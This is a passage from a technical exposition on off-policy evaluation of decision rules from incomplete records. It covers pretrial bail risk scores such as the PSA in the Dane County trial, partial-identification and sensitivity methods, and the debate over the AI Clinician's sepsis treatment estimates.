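$$FP_{\text{score}} - FP_{\text{judge}} = \underbrace{P(\text{score: cash, judge: bond, no crime})}_{\text{observed}} - \underbrace{P(\text{score: bond, judge: cash, no crime})}_{\text{outcome unseen}}$$

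where "no crime" means that the defendant would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge and the score agree, they make the same errors and the case drops out of the comparison.

In the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge did not see the score in 943 cases. In those cases, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the 195 were arrested for a new crime. Following the score would then have imposed cash bail on 65 people who were later arrested and, unnecessarily, on 130 who were not.

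If all 89 would have behaved, the judge made 89 false positives that the score would have avoided, but the score still has 41 more false positives than the judge. If none of them would have behaved, the score has 130 more. The score therefore imposes more unnecessary bail whatever the 89 would have done, but its total number of errors could be anywhere from 24 lower to 154 higher than the judge's.

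Whether the score or the judge is better then depends on how bad each type of error is. In the case most favorable to the score, it prevents 65 false negatives but adds 41 false positives. The judge is certain to be the better choice only if a false positive counts at least 65/41, or about 1.6, times as much as a false negative.

The real results show the same pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, with no clear overall difference in false negatives. Across ratios from 0.01 to 100, the data favor the judge if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and favor neither below that. When both errors count equally, the score's total error rate for new crime was significantly higher than the judge's among non-white defendants, but not in the whole sample. The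 preprint also reports that the score had a significantly higher total error rate for violent crime. Only about 5% of defendants committed a violent crime, so almost any extra cash bail counts as an error.

Because this method needs only a recommendation for each file, it can evaluate rules that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 too would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, again with no clear difference in false negatives. The experiment tested one model, now far behind the best, with one prompt and without the police account that the judge had read, so it supports little beyond the conclusion that this model was too harsh. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same trial to try to design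 a better scoring rule.

### Why the range was narrow enough to help

The range is informative in Dane County because the judge was usually more lenient than the score, and outcomes are recorded when defendants are released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in 9,855 cases from a sister trial in Utah. Judges who had not seen the PSA set cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, and judges who had seen it did so in 46.1%. With outcomes missing for so many disagreements, the range for the difference in total error rates would be roughly 90 percentage points wide, compared with at most about 15 in Dane County.

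The Utah researchers therefore assume that there is no hidden information. This assumption is unusually well supported because Utah judges made these decisions from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the officers' accounts. They use a language model's internal representation of those accounts to adjust for what the judges read.

*Triage Score* also questions what should count as a correct decision. In the Dane County analysis, cash bail counts as correct for a person who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. Imai and colleagues instead value a decision by what would happen under each option, which lets a court distinguish people whom bail would deter from people it would not affect.

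*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results from Dane County. The PSA changed decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it, and missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

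Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA ranked risk poorly in the county, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail itself also seemed to change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect score would have little to improve. The county began printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020 without waiting for these results, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Many cases still had up to two years of follow-up left at that point.

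### What could explain the disagreement

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, interim data |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Tool | Built and updated on local cases | PSA, with the same scoring in every county |
| Harsher option, tool | 16% | 36% |
| Harsher option, judges | 17% | 25% |
| Basis of comparison | Each judge's own release rate | The tool's own threshold |

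The most likely explanation is that the PSA's threshold for cash bail was lower than the judge's. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants in Dane County, and the judge imposed it on 25%. About three quarters of defendants there committed no new crime, so a rule that sets cash bail more often will usually impose it unnecessarily on more people, even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. The trial shows that the recommendations were too harsh for anyone who puts enough weight on avoiding unnecessary bail, but not that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

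Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they don't have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. If two rules jail the same number of people, each additional person whom one rule correctly jails replaces someone it would have jailed needlessly. Both kinds of error then fall together, and the rule that ranks people better is preferable whatever weights a court uses. The mid-Atlantic result is therefore about skill at ranking, while the Dane County result also reflects strictness, so the two results can both be true.

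A difference in threshold may not fully explain the different results, because the tools and the judges also differed. The mid-Atlantic scores were highly predictive, nearly matching boosted trees, whereas the PSA barely separated defendants by risk in Dane County. The Dane County judge could also hear from lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from paper. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original Dane County analysis covers a single judge. If one in ten mid-Atlantic judges could beat the algorithm, the Dane County judge may have been another who could.

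The studies also define the decision slightly differently. The mid-Atlantic study records whether a defendant was released, while the Dane County study records whether the judge required cash bail. A defendant who pays bail therefore counts as released in the first study but as having received the harsher decision in the second. This difference could change the size of the estimates considerably, but it doesn't by itself explain why the PSA produced so many more false positives than the judge.

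Lack of data cannot explain that finding either, since it was statistically significant. Lack of data is a bigger concern for the finding that showing the score made no difference. The 2.4 extra points of misconduct among released defendants in the mid-Atlantic city correspond to about 4 points of total error across all cases. A trial like Dane County's would need about 13,000 cases, more than twice as many as Dane County's enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point improvement.

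Researchers could begin to test the threshold explanation with the existing Dane County data. They would raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail for 25% of defendants, breaking ties at random, and calculate the range again. If following the score would still clearly result in more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions, the threshold could not be the whole explanation. The result might be inconclusive, because a more lenient score would more often recommend against cash bail where the judge imposed it, and the data don't show how those defendants would have behaved without it.

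A new trial could fill that gap. A court with many judges would assign cases to them at random and use a lottery to decide who sees the score. In a random fraction of the cases where the score recommends release and the judge wants bail or jail, the court would follow the score. These are the cases whose outcomes are missing, and following the score in them could only make a decision more lenient. If the researchers also calculated a locally built score for the same defendants, and set the thresholds of both scores to match each judge's release rate, they could tell whether the judges' performance depended on the threshold, the tool or the judge.

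## Changing a fixed bail rule when the records allow only a range

Many courts cannot run such a trial and must decide from existing records. Those records may support only a range of possible results for a new rule, from harm to improvement. This is especially likely with a fixed scoring rule such as the PSA, which always gives identical files the same score, so nobody has seen how those cases turn out under a different score.

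### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a target rule would release a kind of defendant whom judges have always jailed, and that these defendants make up 10% of all cases. If released, they might all return to court, or none of them might. The records would be identical either way, because judges jailed all of these defendants. But if none returned, the target rule's value, measured as the share of all cases without a missed court date, would be 10 percentage points lower than if they all did, with everything else equal.

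Call the two values V₁ and V₂. Every estimator is a calculation on the records, so it produces the same estimate in both worlds, and

$$|\hat V - V_1| + |\hat V - V_2| \;\ge\; |V_1 - V_2| = 0.10$$

The estimate must therefore be off by at least 5 points in one of the worlds. This is true of importance weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimation. A larger log doesn't help, because every additional case of this kind is missing the same information. A regression model will still output a prediction for these defendants, but the prediction relies on the assumption that they resemble people whom judges did release.

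Hidden information causes the same problem even when overlap looks healthy, as in the earlier example of the courtroom warning sign.

### The widest possible range

Suppose that judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and that 100 of the 700 missed court, a failure rate of 14.3%. A new rule would also release 700 people. Of these, 650 are people the judges released, 80 of whom missed court, and the other 50 are people the judges jailed. At best, all 50 would attend. At worst, none would:

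$$\frac{80 + 0}{700} = 11.4\% \;\le\; \text{new failure rate} \;\le\; \frac{80 + 50}{700} = 18.6\%$$

The old rate of 14.3% lies inside this range, so we cannot tell from the records whether the new rule is better. The 50 people whom the new rule would jail instead account for 20 missed court dates, so the new rule is better if fewer than 20 (40%) of the 50 people it would newly release would miss court. That threshold is almost three times the average rate, so a reviewer might think the new rule is probably better, but the true rate among those newly released could exceed 40% if the judges had strong reasons for jailing them.

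The range widens with the number of people the new rule would release from jail. It is about 7 points wide for 50 people and would be about 29 points wide for 200. A court that wants a precise estimate from old records should therefore consider small changes first.

### Counting only the cases where two rules differ

The range can become much wider if the court also counts needless jailings as errors, because nobody knows how many of the 300 people in jail would have attended. Much of this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between the rules, because both would jail the same 250 people.

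Let m be the number of the 50 newly released people who would miss court, and n the number of the 250 people jailed under both rules who would have attended. The judges' errors are the 100 missed court dates and the needless jailings, which number 50 − m among the first group and n among the second. The new rule's errors are 80 + m missed court dates, n needless jailings among the 250, and 30 among the people it would newly jail. The difference is

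$$\underbrace{(80 + m + 30 + n)}_{\text{new rule}} - \underbrace{(100 + 50 - m + n)}_{\text{judges}} = 2m - 40$$

The unknown n cancels and m is between 0 and 50, so the new rule makes between 40 fewer and 60 more errors than the judges. A reviewer who calculated each rule's range separately would find 100 to 400 errors for the judges and 110 to 410 for the new rule. Subtracting the ends of those ranges would give a difference of between 290 fewer and 310 more errors. That range is far too wide because it allows the same 250 people to behave differently under the two rules.

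Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, work out this cancellation for several performance measures. The Dane County comparison of the judge with the score relied on the same idea. How much it helps depends on the measure. It doesn't help with the failure rate among released people, because that rate already excludes anyone both rules would jail.

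After cancellation, the range in the bail example still includes zero, so the question remains open. The reviewer can narrow the range further only by assuming something about the 50.

### Limits on the effect of hidden information

The worst case assumes that the 50 people judges jailed would all have missed court, which is hard to believe if released people with similar files usually attended. *Sensitivity analysis* replaces this assumption with a limit on how much hidden facts could matter, then varies the limit.

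Suppose that released defendants with files like those of the 50 missed court 20% of the time. Their odds of missing court (the probability of missing divided by the probability of attending) were 1 to 4. The reviewer might assume that hidden facts could raise or lower those odds by at most a factor of two or three for the people in jail.

| Largest effect of hidden facts on the odds | Failure rate of the 50 | New rule's failure rate |
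|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12.9% |
| Factor of 2 | 11% to 33% | 12.2% to 13.8% |
| Factor of 3 | 8% to 43% | 12.0% to 14.5% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 11.4% to 18.6% |

The judges' rate was 14.3%, so the new rule is better unless hidden facts raised the odds by a factor of more than about 2.7. The court still has to judge whether a factor that large is plausible, but that is easier than judging whether any hidden information exists.

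A common variant, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes a limit on how strongly hidden facts influence the decision. Guerdan and colleagues applied it to about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a program of extra care, using a synthetic version of the data to protect privacy. They compared decisions by doctors who saw a risk score with decisions based on the score alone, and measured the share of rejections that were correct. When they used the cancellation, the score alone did worse in every group of patients except white patients under 65. When they instead calculated separate ranges and subtracted them, under the same assumption about hidden facts, they could draw a conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over.

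A fixed limit on the odds is still a guess. In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) tried to make it less arbitrary, using 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city where judges either released defendants without payment or set bail. Their model gives each defendant a hidden level of risk. A higher level makes the judge more likely to set bail and the defendant more likely to miss court. The strength of these effects can vary across ten groups of defendants, ordered by predicted risk, but is similar in neighboring groups.

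To test the method, the researchers simulated a version of the data in which they knew what each defendant would do under either decision. They then hid most of the recorded facts from the model, giving it only age in one test, age and gender in another, and age, gender and the number of earlier missed court dates in a third. In all three, the true failure rates fell within the model's ranges, which were widest when it had only age. An older method that let hidden facts double or triple the odds produced ranges of roughly constant width that often excluded the true rates.

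In the real data, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants missed court. For rules that would release almost everyone, the ordinary estimate of missed court dates, which assumes no hidden information, was below the whole range, as expected if judges had set bail for people riskier than their files showed. The ranges also widened as the rules moved further from what judges had done. Even so, some rules would have released more people than the judges did and led to fewer missed court dates.

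That is encouraging evidence for moderate changes to the rule, but it depends on the assumed form of the hidden risk. The simulations hid facts that courts normally record, such as past failures to appear, and a judge's courtroom impressions may work differently. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis of the records can test this assumption.

These methods usually also assume that the new rule uses only the recorded facts. Guerdan and colleagues note that if the new rule can also use unrecorded facts, the range tends to be too wide to be useful.

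### Differences between judges as an instrument

Randomly assigning cases to judges can narrow the range, even if we assume no limit on what judges know. Statisticians call the judge an *instrument*, which is something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Here, that means the judge must affect court attendance only through the decision to release or jail.

Consider defendants with the same recorded facts. Per 100 cases, judge A releases 60 defendants, of whom 6 miss court. If A had released everyone, between 6 and 46 would have missed court. Judge B releases 80, of whom 10 miss court, so the corresponding range is 10 to 30. Judge C releases 78, of whom only 4 miss court, for a range of 4 to 26. The judges receive comparable defendants, so the true number is the same for all three, apart from chance, and must lie between 10 and 26. In general, let $m_j$ be the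 share of judge j's defendants who go free and miss court, and $d_j$ the share whom the judge jails. The failure rate p if everyone were released satisfies

$$\max_j\, m_j \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min_j\,(m_j + d_j)$$

The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) extends them to outcomes with more than two categories. The worst-case test in the New York bail study used similar reasoning.

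A single estimate, rather than a range, requires a further assumption. Judge B releases 20 more people per 100 cases than judge A and has 4 more missed court dates, which suggests a failure rate of 4/20, or 20%. This ratio is the failure rate for the whole group only if the difference in leniency between the judges is unrelated to defendants' hidden risk. Suppose both judges jail everyone who shows an obvious warning sign and disagree only about the rest. The ratio then describes only people without the sign and leaves out the riskiest defendants. Chen and colleagues prove that the assumption about leniency is necessary as well as sufficient for the general version of this formula, but consider it too strong for many applications.

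The same figures give a different answer if we assume that the failure rate among released defendants rises in a straight line with the release rate. The failure rate is 10% for A and 12.5% for B, so a line through these two points, like the one in the mid-Atlantic study, reaches 15% when everyone is released. Both 15% and 20% fit the range, and we cannot tell from the records which is right.

According to Guerdan and colleagues, Rambachan and co-authors showed in 2022 that assumptions about either limits on hidden information or differences between judges imply a lower and an upper limit on the average risk of jailed people with a given file. A reviewer can use the limits from either kind of assumption in the same calculation to compare two rules.

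*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses instruments to evaluate policy changes under which judges still make the decisions, such as a quota that makes them release more defendants. The result also depends on whom each judge would choose to release under the quota. The framework assumes that the quota does not affect which judge hears which case.

### An improvement that holds however the gaps are filled

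Sometimes a reviewer can show, without assuming anything about the missing outcomes, that a rule should change. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies this for an algorithm that affects two groups, such as Black and white defendants. The paper scores each rule on its error rate in each group and on the gap between the groups in how often the rule selects people. A rule is on the *fairness–accuracy frontier* if no other rule does better on one of these three measures without doing worse on another. Whether a rule is on the frontier matters in US employment law, where a selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

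The paper's method fills in every missing outcome as if the existing rule was right, which makes that rule as hard to beat as possible. If an alternative still has fewer errors in both groups and no larger gap in selection, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

For example, suppose the existing rule predicts that all 100 defendants with a certain file would miss court. Judges released 80 of them, and 60 attended. The rule was therefore wrong about at least 60 people. The opposite prediction was wrong about at most 40 people: the 20 who were released and missed court and, at worst, all 20 in jail. Reversing the prediction would prevent at least 20 errors. For a single kind of file, a reversal is guaranteed to reduce errors only if the existing rule was provably wrong about more than half of all the defendants with that file, including those in jail.

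The paper proves that if the records show the existing algorithm is not on the frontier, there is a single replacement that reduces errors in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. It also shows how to find the replacement with the largest guaranteed gain. The result is strong because it assumes nothing about why judges released some people and jailed others. It does require that judges released some defendants with each kind of file, and that both outcomes occurred among them. The researchers have not yet published an application to real data.

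### Raising the threshold for the violence warning

The PSA is a harder case because it offers no overlap. The Dane County lottery randomized only whether the judge saw the assessment, not the scores or recommendations, so an importance weight for a different score would require dividing by zero.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* uses the interim data from the trial to examine whether the court could still improve the PSA, starting with its warning of violent crime. The PSA adds up points for five risk factors and issues the warning at 4 points or more. The warning triggers an automatic recommendation of cash bail with the strictest supervision. Defendants in the trial had between 0 and 6 points.

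At each point total, the researchers compared cases where the judge saw the assessment with cases where the judge did not. Because of the lottery, hidden information cannot bias this comparison. But the data show the effect of an assessment without a warning only for people with 0 to 3 points, and with a warning only for people with 4 or more. To evaluate a threshold of 6, the court needs to know what would happen if people with 4 or 5 points got no warning.

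The researchers therefore assume that the effect changes only gradually from one score to the next. Let τ(a, s) be the effect of showing the judge an assessment with a warning (a = 1) or without one (a = 0) for defendants with s points. The effect is measured on the share of people who commit no violent crime. Then

$$|\tau(a, s) - \tau(a, s')| \;\le\; \lambda_a\,|s - s'|$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing an assessment without a warning has no effect on the share of people who commit a violent crime when the score is 3, and that the effect can change by at most 2 percentage points for each one-point change in the score. At a score of 5, showing such an assessment could then increase that share by at most 4 percentage points.

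Nobody can estimate the true λ from the data at scores where the effect has not been observed. The researchers took the largest change they observed between neighboring scores, 1.6 percentage points without a warning and 43.3 with one, and multiplied each by a safety factor of 1 to 10. With a factor of 3, an assessment with a warning could have almost any effect on people below 4 points, so there is no basis in the data for extending the warning to them. Removing the warning from people at 4 or 5 points requires less extrapolation, because the effects without a warning hardly vary from score to score.

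The next step is to choose the rule whose worst case is best. Write $\tilde\pi$ for the existing rule, Π for the set of rules under consideration, and M for all the patterns of outcomes that fit both the data and the assumption. The chosen rule solves

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\min_{m \in M}\;\big\{V(\pi, m) - V(\tilde\pi)\big\}$$

The existing rule is one of the candidates, and its gain over itself is always zero, so the court keeps it if every alternative could do harm. If the assumption is correct, the chosen rule is at least as good as the existing one, apart from sampling error. To allow for that error, the main analysis uses 80% confidence ranges, which still leave a considerable chance of a mistake.

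The answer also depends on how bad a violent crime is considered to be relative to a warning. The researchers assign a loss of 1 to each warning and a loss of u to each violent crime. In the invented example, removing the warning from someone with 5 points reduces the loss by 1 and adds at most 0.04u, assuming that the warning had no effect on violent crime. The change is worth making even in the worst case if u is below 25.

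In the real data, raising the threshold from 4 to 6, which would eliminate 95% of the warnings, was justified for values of u up to 7, even with a safety factor of 10. With a factor of 3, the method returned to the old threshold once u reached 13. Support for the change was strong because the warnings seemed to achieve little. Among defendants with more than 4 points, seeing the assessment made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail, but violent crime did not fall to match among those with 5 points. A meaningful effect on violent crime appeared only at 6 points.

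The public and its officials should decide whether u is 5 or 15. The paper cites a survey by Stevenson and Mayson (2022) in which half of people considered being assaulted as bad as spending between five days and six months in jail. If a warning were as harmful as a month in jail, u would be between 1/6 and 6, and the change would be justified. But a warning only makes jail more likely, so the appropriate value may be higher.

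Choosing by the worst case can also mean rejecting a rule with more to gain than to lose. Suppose a comparison of judges shows that between 10% and 50% of the 50 newly released people in the earlier example would miss court. The new rule would lead to between 85 and 105 missed court dates, compared with 100 under the judges. A court that looks only at the worst case keeps the old rule to avoid 5 extra missed dates. A court that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would switch, because keeping the old rule could lead to 15 missed dates that switching would have prevented.

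### Changes the data could not justify

The researchers also tried new weights for the risk factors behind the violence warning. They assumed that each factor adds a separate amount to the effect of showing the assessment. For intermediate values of u, the method gave less weight to earlier violent convictions and to whether the current charge was violent. Once u reached 14, it kept the original weights. This result is less secure than the one for the new threshold, because the researchers found some evidence that the factors interact. When they allowed for interactions between pairs of factors, the method recommended no change.

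The analysis found no good case for changing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for missed court dates and new crime. Even under the simple additive assumption, separating the effects of each score's six levels would require cases at every level for every value of every risk factor. The PSA's formula makes many of those combinations impossible, so more cases scored with the same formula would not supply them.

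The table that turns those two scores into a bail recommendation also stayed the same, except when the researchers both gave violent crime a low penalty and required a low level of confidence. Under the additive assumption, they could estimate from the data the effect of recommending cash bail for people with middling scores, 2 to 4 for missed court dates and 3 to 4 for new crime. But only three defendants with a new-crime score of 3 had received that recommendation. The method favors existing rules, and the researchers stress that a lack of strong evidence for changing the current table does not mean the table is good.

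## Sepsis treatment and chains of dependent decisions

In the news and bail cases, each decision concerns a separate visit or defendant. In intensive care, doctors treat the same patient every few hours, and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. Under a new treatment rule, patients would receive different doses, and their conditions would soon differ from those in the records. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the result of a whole series of decisions.

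Much of the research on this problem concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to restore blood volume and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, to raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs later. Doctors disagree about doses and timing, so similar patients in the records often received different treatment.

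### The AI Clinician

In 2018, a team led by Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of both treatments. It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding a series of decisions that leads to a high total score. The team worked from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, using 80% of them to build the rule:

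1. They cut each record, which covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps with 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups. Each group is a *state*, a summary of the patient's condition.
3. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.
4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state, to discharge or to death. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
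5. They scored survival for 90 days as +100 and death as −100, with a discount of 1% per step, and calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected score.

The team repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the rule with the highest lower-bound estimate of value on the remaining 20% of the Boston records. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, with survival to discharge as the outcome. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the program's. The team concluded that the program's treatment was reliably better on average. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's recommendations. The program recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

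These numbers imply a very large benefit. A survivor adds at most 100 to the score and a death subtracts nearly as much, so the average can reach 84.5 only if no more than about 8% of patients die, compared with the 16.4% who actually died in the test hospitals. The designers noted that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

The trade article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* went further, reporting that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Nobody could have observed that, because each patient received only one course of treatment.

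### Multiplying the weights

The estimate of 84.5 came from importance weighting, applied to a whole series of decisions. Let $s_t$ be the patient's state at step t and $a_t$ the action. The probability of an entire record τ under the doctors' rule π₀ is

$$P_0(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_1)$ describes the patients on arrival, and the last factor describes how they respond to treatment. Under the target rule π, only the dosing probabilities change. Everything else cancels when we divide one probability by the other, which leaves the *trajectory weight*:

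$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If R is the final outcome, the expected value of wR over the doctors' records is the sum of $P_0(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,R(\tau)$ over all possible records. This equals the sum of $P_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)$, which is V(π). The estimator is therefore unbiased, as in the single-step case, but overlap and the absence of hidden information must now hold at every step.

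The trouble is the size of the product. If the target rule always chooses one particular dose, a single disagreement with the doctor sets the weight of the whole record to zero. Suppose that doctors choose the rule's dose with the same probability at each of 20 steps:

| Chance of agreement at each step | Records that follow the rule throughout | Weight of each such record | Expected number among 3,855 patients |
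|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 1.2 | 3,153 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8.2 | 469 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 87 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.004 |

If the probability of following the rule at each decision is 0.5, about one record in a million follows it throughout, and the estimate weights that record as about a million patients. Nearly every log of this size would contain no such record.

The AI Clinician was evaluated using a softened rule that took the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. This gives every record a positive weight but hardly solves the problem, because the softened rule would still follow the recommendations for 20 steps in a row 0.99²⁰ of the time, or 82%. The total weight of any group of records is, on average, proportional to how often the target rule would produce them. On average, then, 82% of the weight belongs to records that match the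 recommendations at every step, and an evaluator whose log contains none of these has only the records that account for the other 18%.

The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, measures the damage. It can't exceed the number of records with nonzero weight.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted the records with nonzero weight. They studied a rule very similar in design to the AI Clinician and learned from the same Boston database. Their paper appeared a few months before the AI Clinician's, and Komorowski and two other designers of the AI Clinician were coauthors. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had treatment that matched the learned rule throughout. The records of these patients were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients.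 Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients.

### Rules that look good because they were rarely tried

Gottesman and colleagues tested a rule that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Under one of the weighted estimators, it seemed to outperform every other rule, including the doctors' own decisions. The only patients whose records matched the rule had needed neither treatment and were less ill to begin with.

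The same anomaly appears in the AI Clinician's results. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way. If it departs from the doctors in difficult cases, the deaths in those cases lower the doctors' score but barely affect its own.

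With enough data, this would not happen, because the few very sick patients whom doctors had treated as the program would have would get large weights and represent the rest. But a sample of 25 matching patients may include none of them. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes the same argument about a rule that withholds treatment from critical patients, and for this and other reasons does not use off-policy evaluation.

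The program's designers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that weighting evaluates the no-drug rule only on the healthiest patients, but denied that their program benefits in the same way. They argued that a program that did would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is a fair answer to the charge that the program learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients who determined the program's score were representative, as the estimate of 84.5 requires.

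Gottesman and colleagues had seen learned rules recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored an alternative that hardly anyone had tried. In their second reply, Komorowski and colleagues say they prevented this by excluding rare transitions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended dose.

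That gives reasonable overlap at a single step, but not over a series. A dose that doctors chose 5% of the time has a step weight of 20, and five such steps in a row multiply to a weight of 3.2 million.

### Different estimators, different winners

Gottesman and colleagues also measured how much the estimated value of a treatment rule depends on the estimation method. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a rule from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. Estimators without self-normalization gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

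A model-based estimate, which predicts outcomes from the observed transitions, was much steadier but far too optimistic. With the discount the researchers used, a value of about 50 corresponds to no deaths, and the model's estimate was about 70. The estimate also scored the rule on the same training records used to learn it, which the New York bail researchers avoided by splitting their data.

A self-normalized doubly robust estimator gave the learned rule a higher value than the doctors' decisions. When the researchers used self-normalized weights without the model, the advantage disappeared. They concluded that the model had overestimated the learned rule's value, which biased the doubly robust estimate upward.

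The rule was also unstable. The researchers grouped patients into 100 states, learned a rule, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new rules agreed with the original on only 26% of doses. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. The AI Clinician's designers did a related check on the evaluation. They kept the program's rule fixed and estimated the doctors' dosing habits from 500 different clusterings. The program's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of the runs, so about a third of the runs showed no clear advantage for the program.

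### Hidden severity and missing time

Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. If the 750 states do not fully capture how ill a patient is, treatment looks more harmful than it is. A doctor may notice a deterioration that the recorded variables miss, and clustering discards some of the information in those variables.

Severity also undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the program's. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. But they also got U-shaped curves for a rule that doses at random and for one that never treats, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were small on the scale of the graph, so a large gap mainly identified patients who had received a lot of medication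 because they were very ill.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their version of the graph. It averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who got a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little counts as a perfect match.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then look as if the doctor gave the drug to someone with normal blood pressure. The designers agreed that four hours is coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

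Jeter and colleagues' attempt to recreate the program is weaker evidence. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But they used hourly time steps and data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably replied that one patient's record under a different model is little evidence about their own model.

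They also checked their transition model by simulating patients under the doctors' rule. In the simulation, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data. This tests the model only under that rule, not for the doses the program would choose instead.

The designers described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients. Both sides agreed that it needed real-time testing before doctors could rely on it.

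### Ways around the long product

*Per-step weighting* applies to problems where outcomes arrive along the way, such as blood sugar readings in diabetes. Later doses can't affect an earlier reading, so the evaluator weights each outcome $r_t$ only by the steps up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \Big(\prod_{k \le t}\rho_{ik}\Big)\, r_{it}$$

If the logged decision has a 0.5 chance of agreeing with the evaluated policy at each step, one record in eight is informative about an outcome at step 3. The method needs the same assumptions as trajectory weighting. But it helps little with sepsis when the only outcome is survival, because survival is recorded at the end and is still weighted by the product of the ratios from every step.

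*Sequential doubly robust estimation* starts from a model $\hat q(s, a)$ that predicts the total future outcome if the patient gets action a now and the target rule takes over afterwards. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the average of those predictions over the rule's own choice of action. The estimate for one patient is

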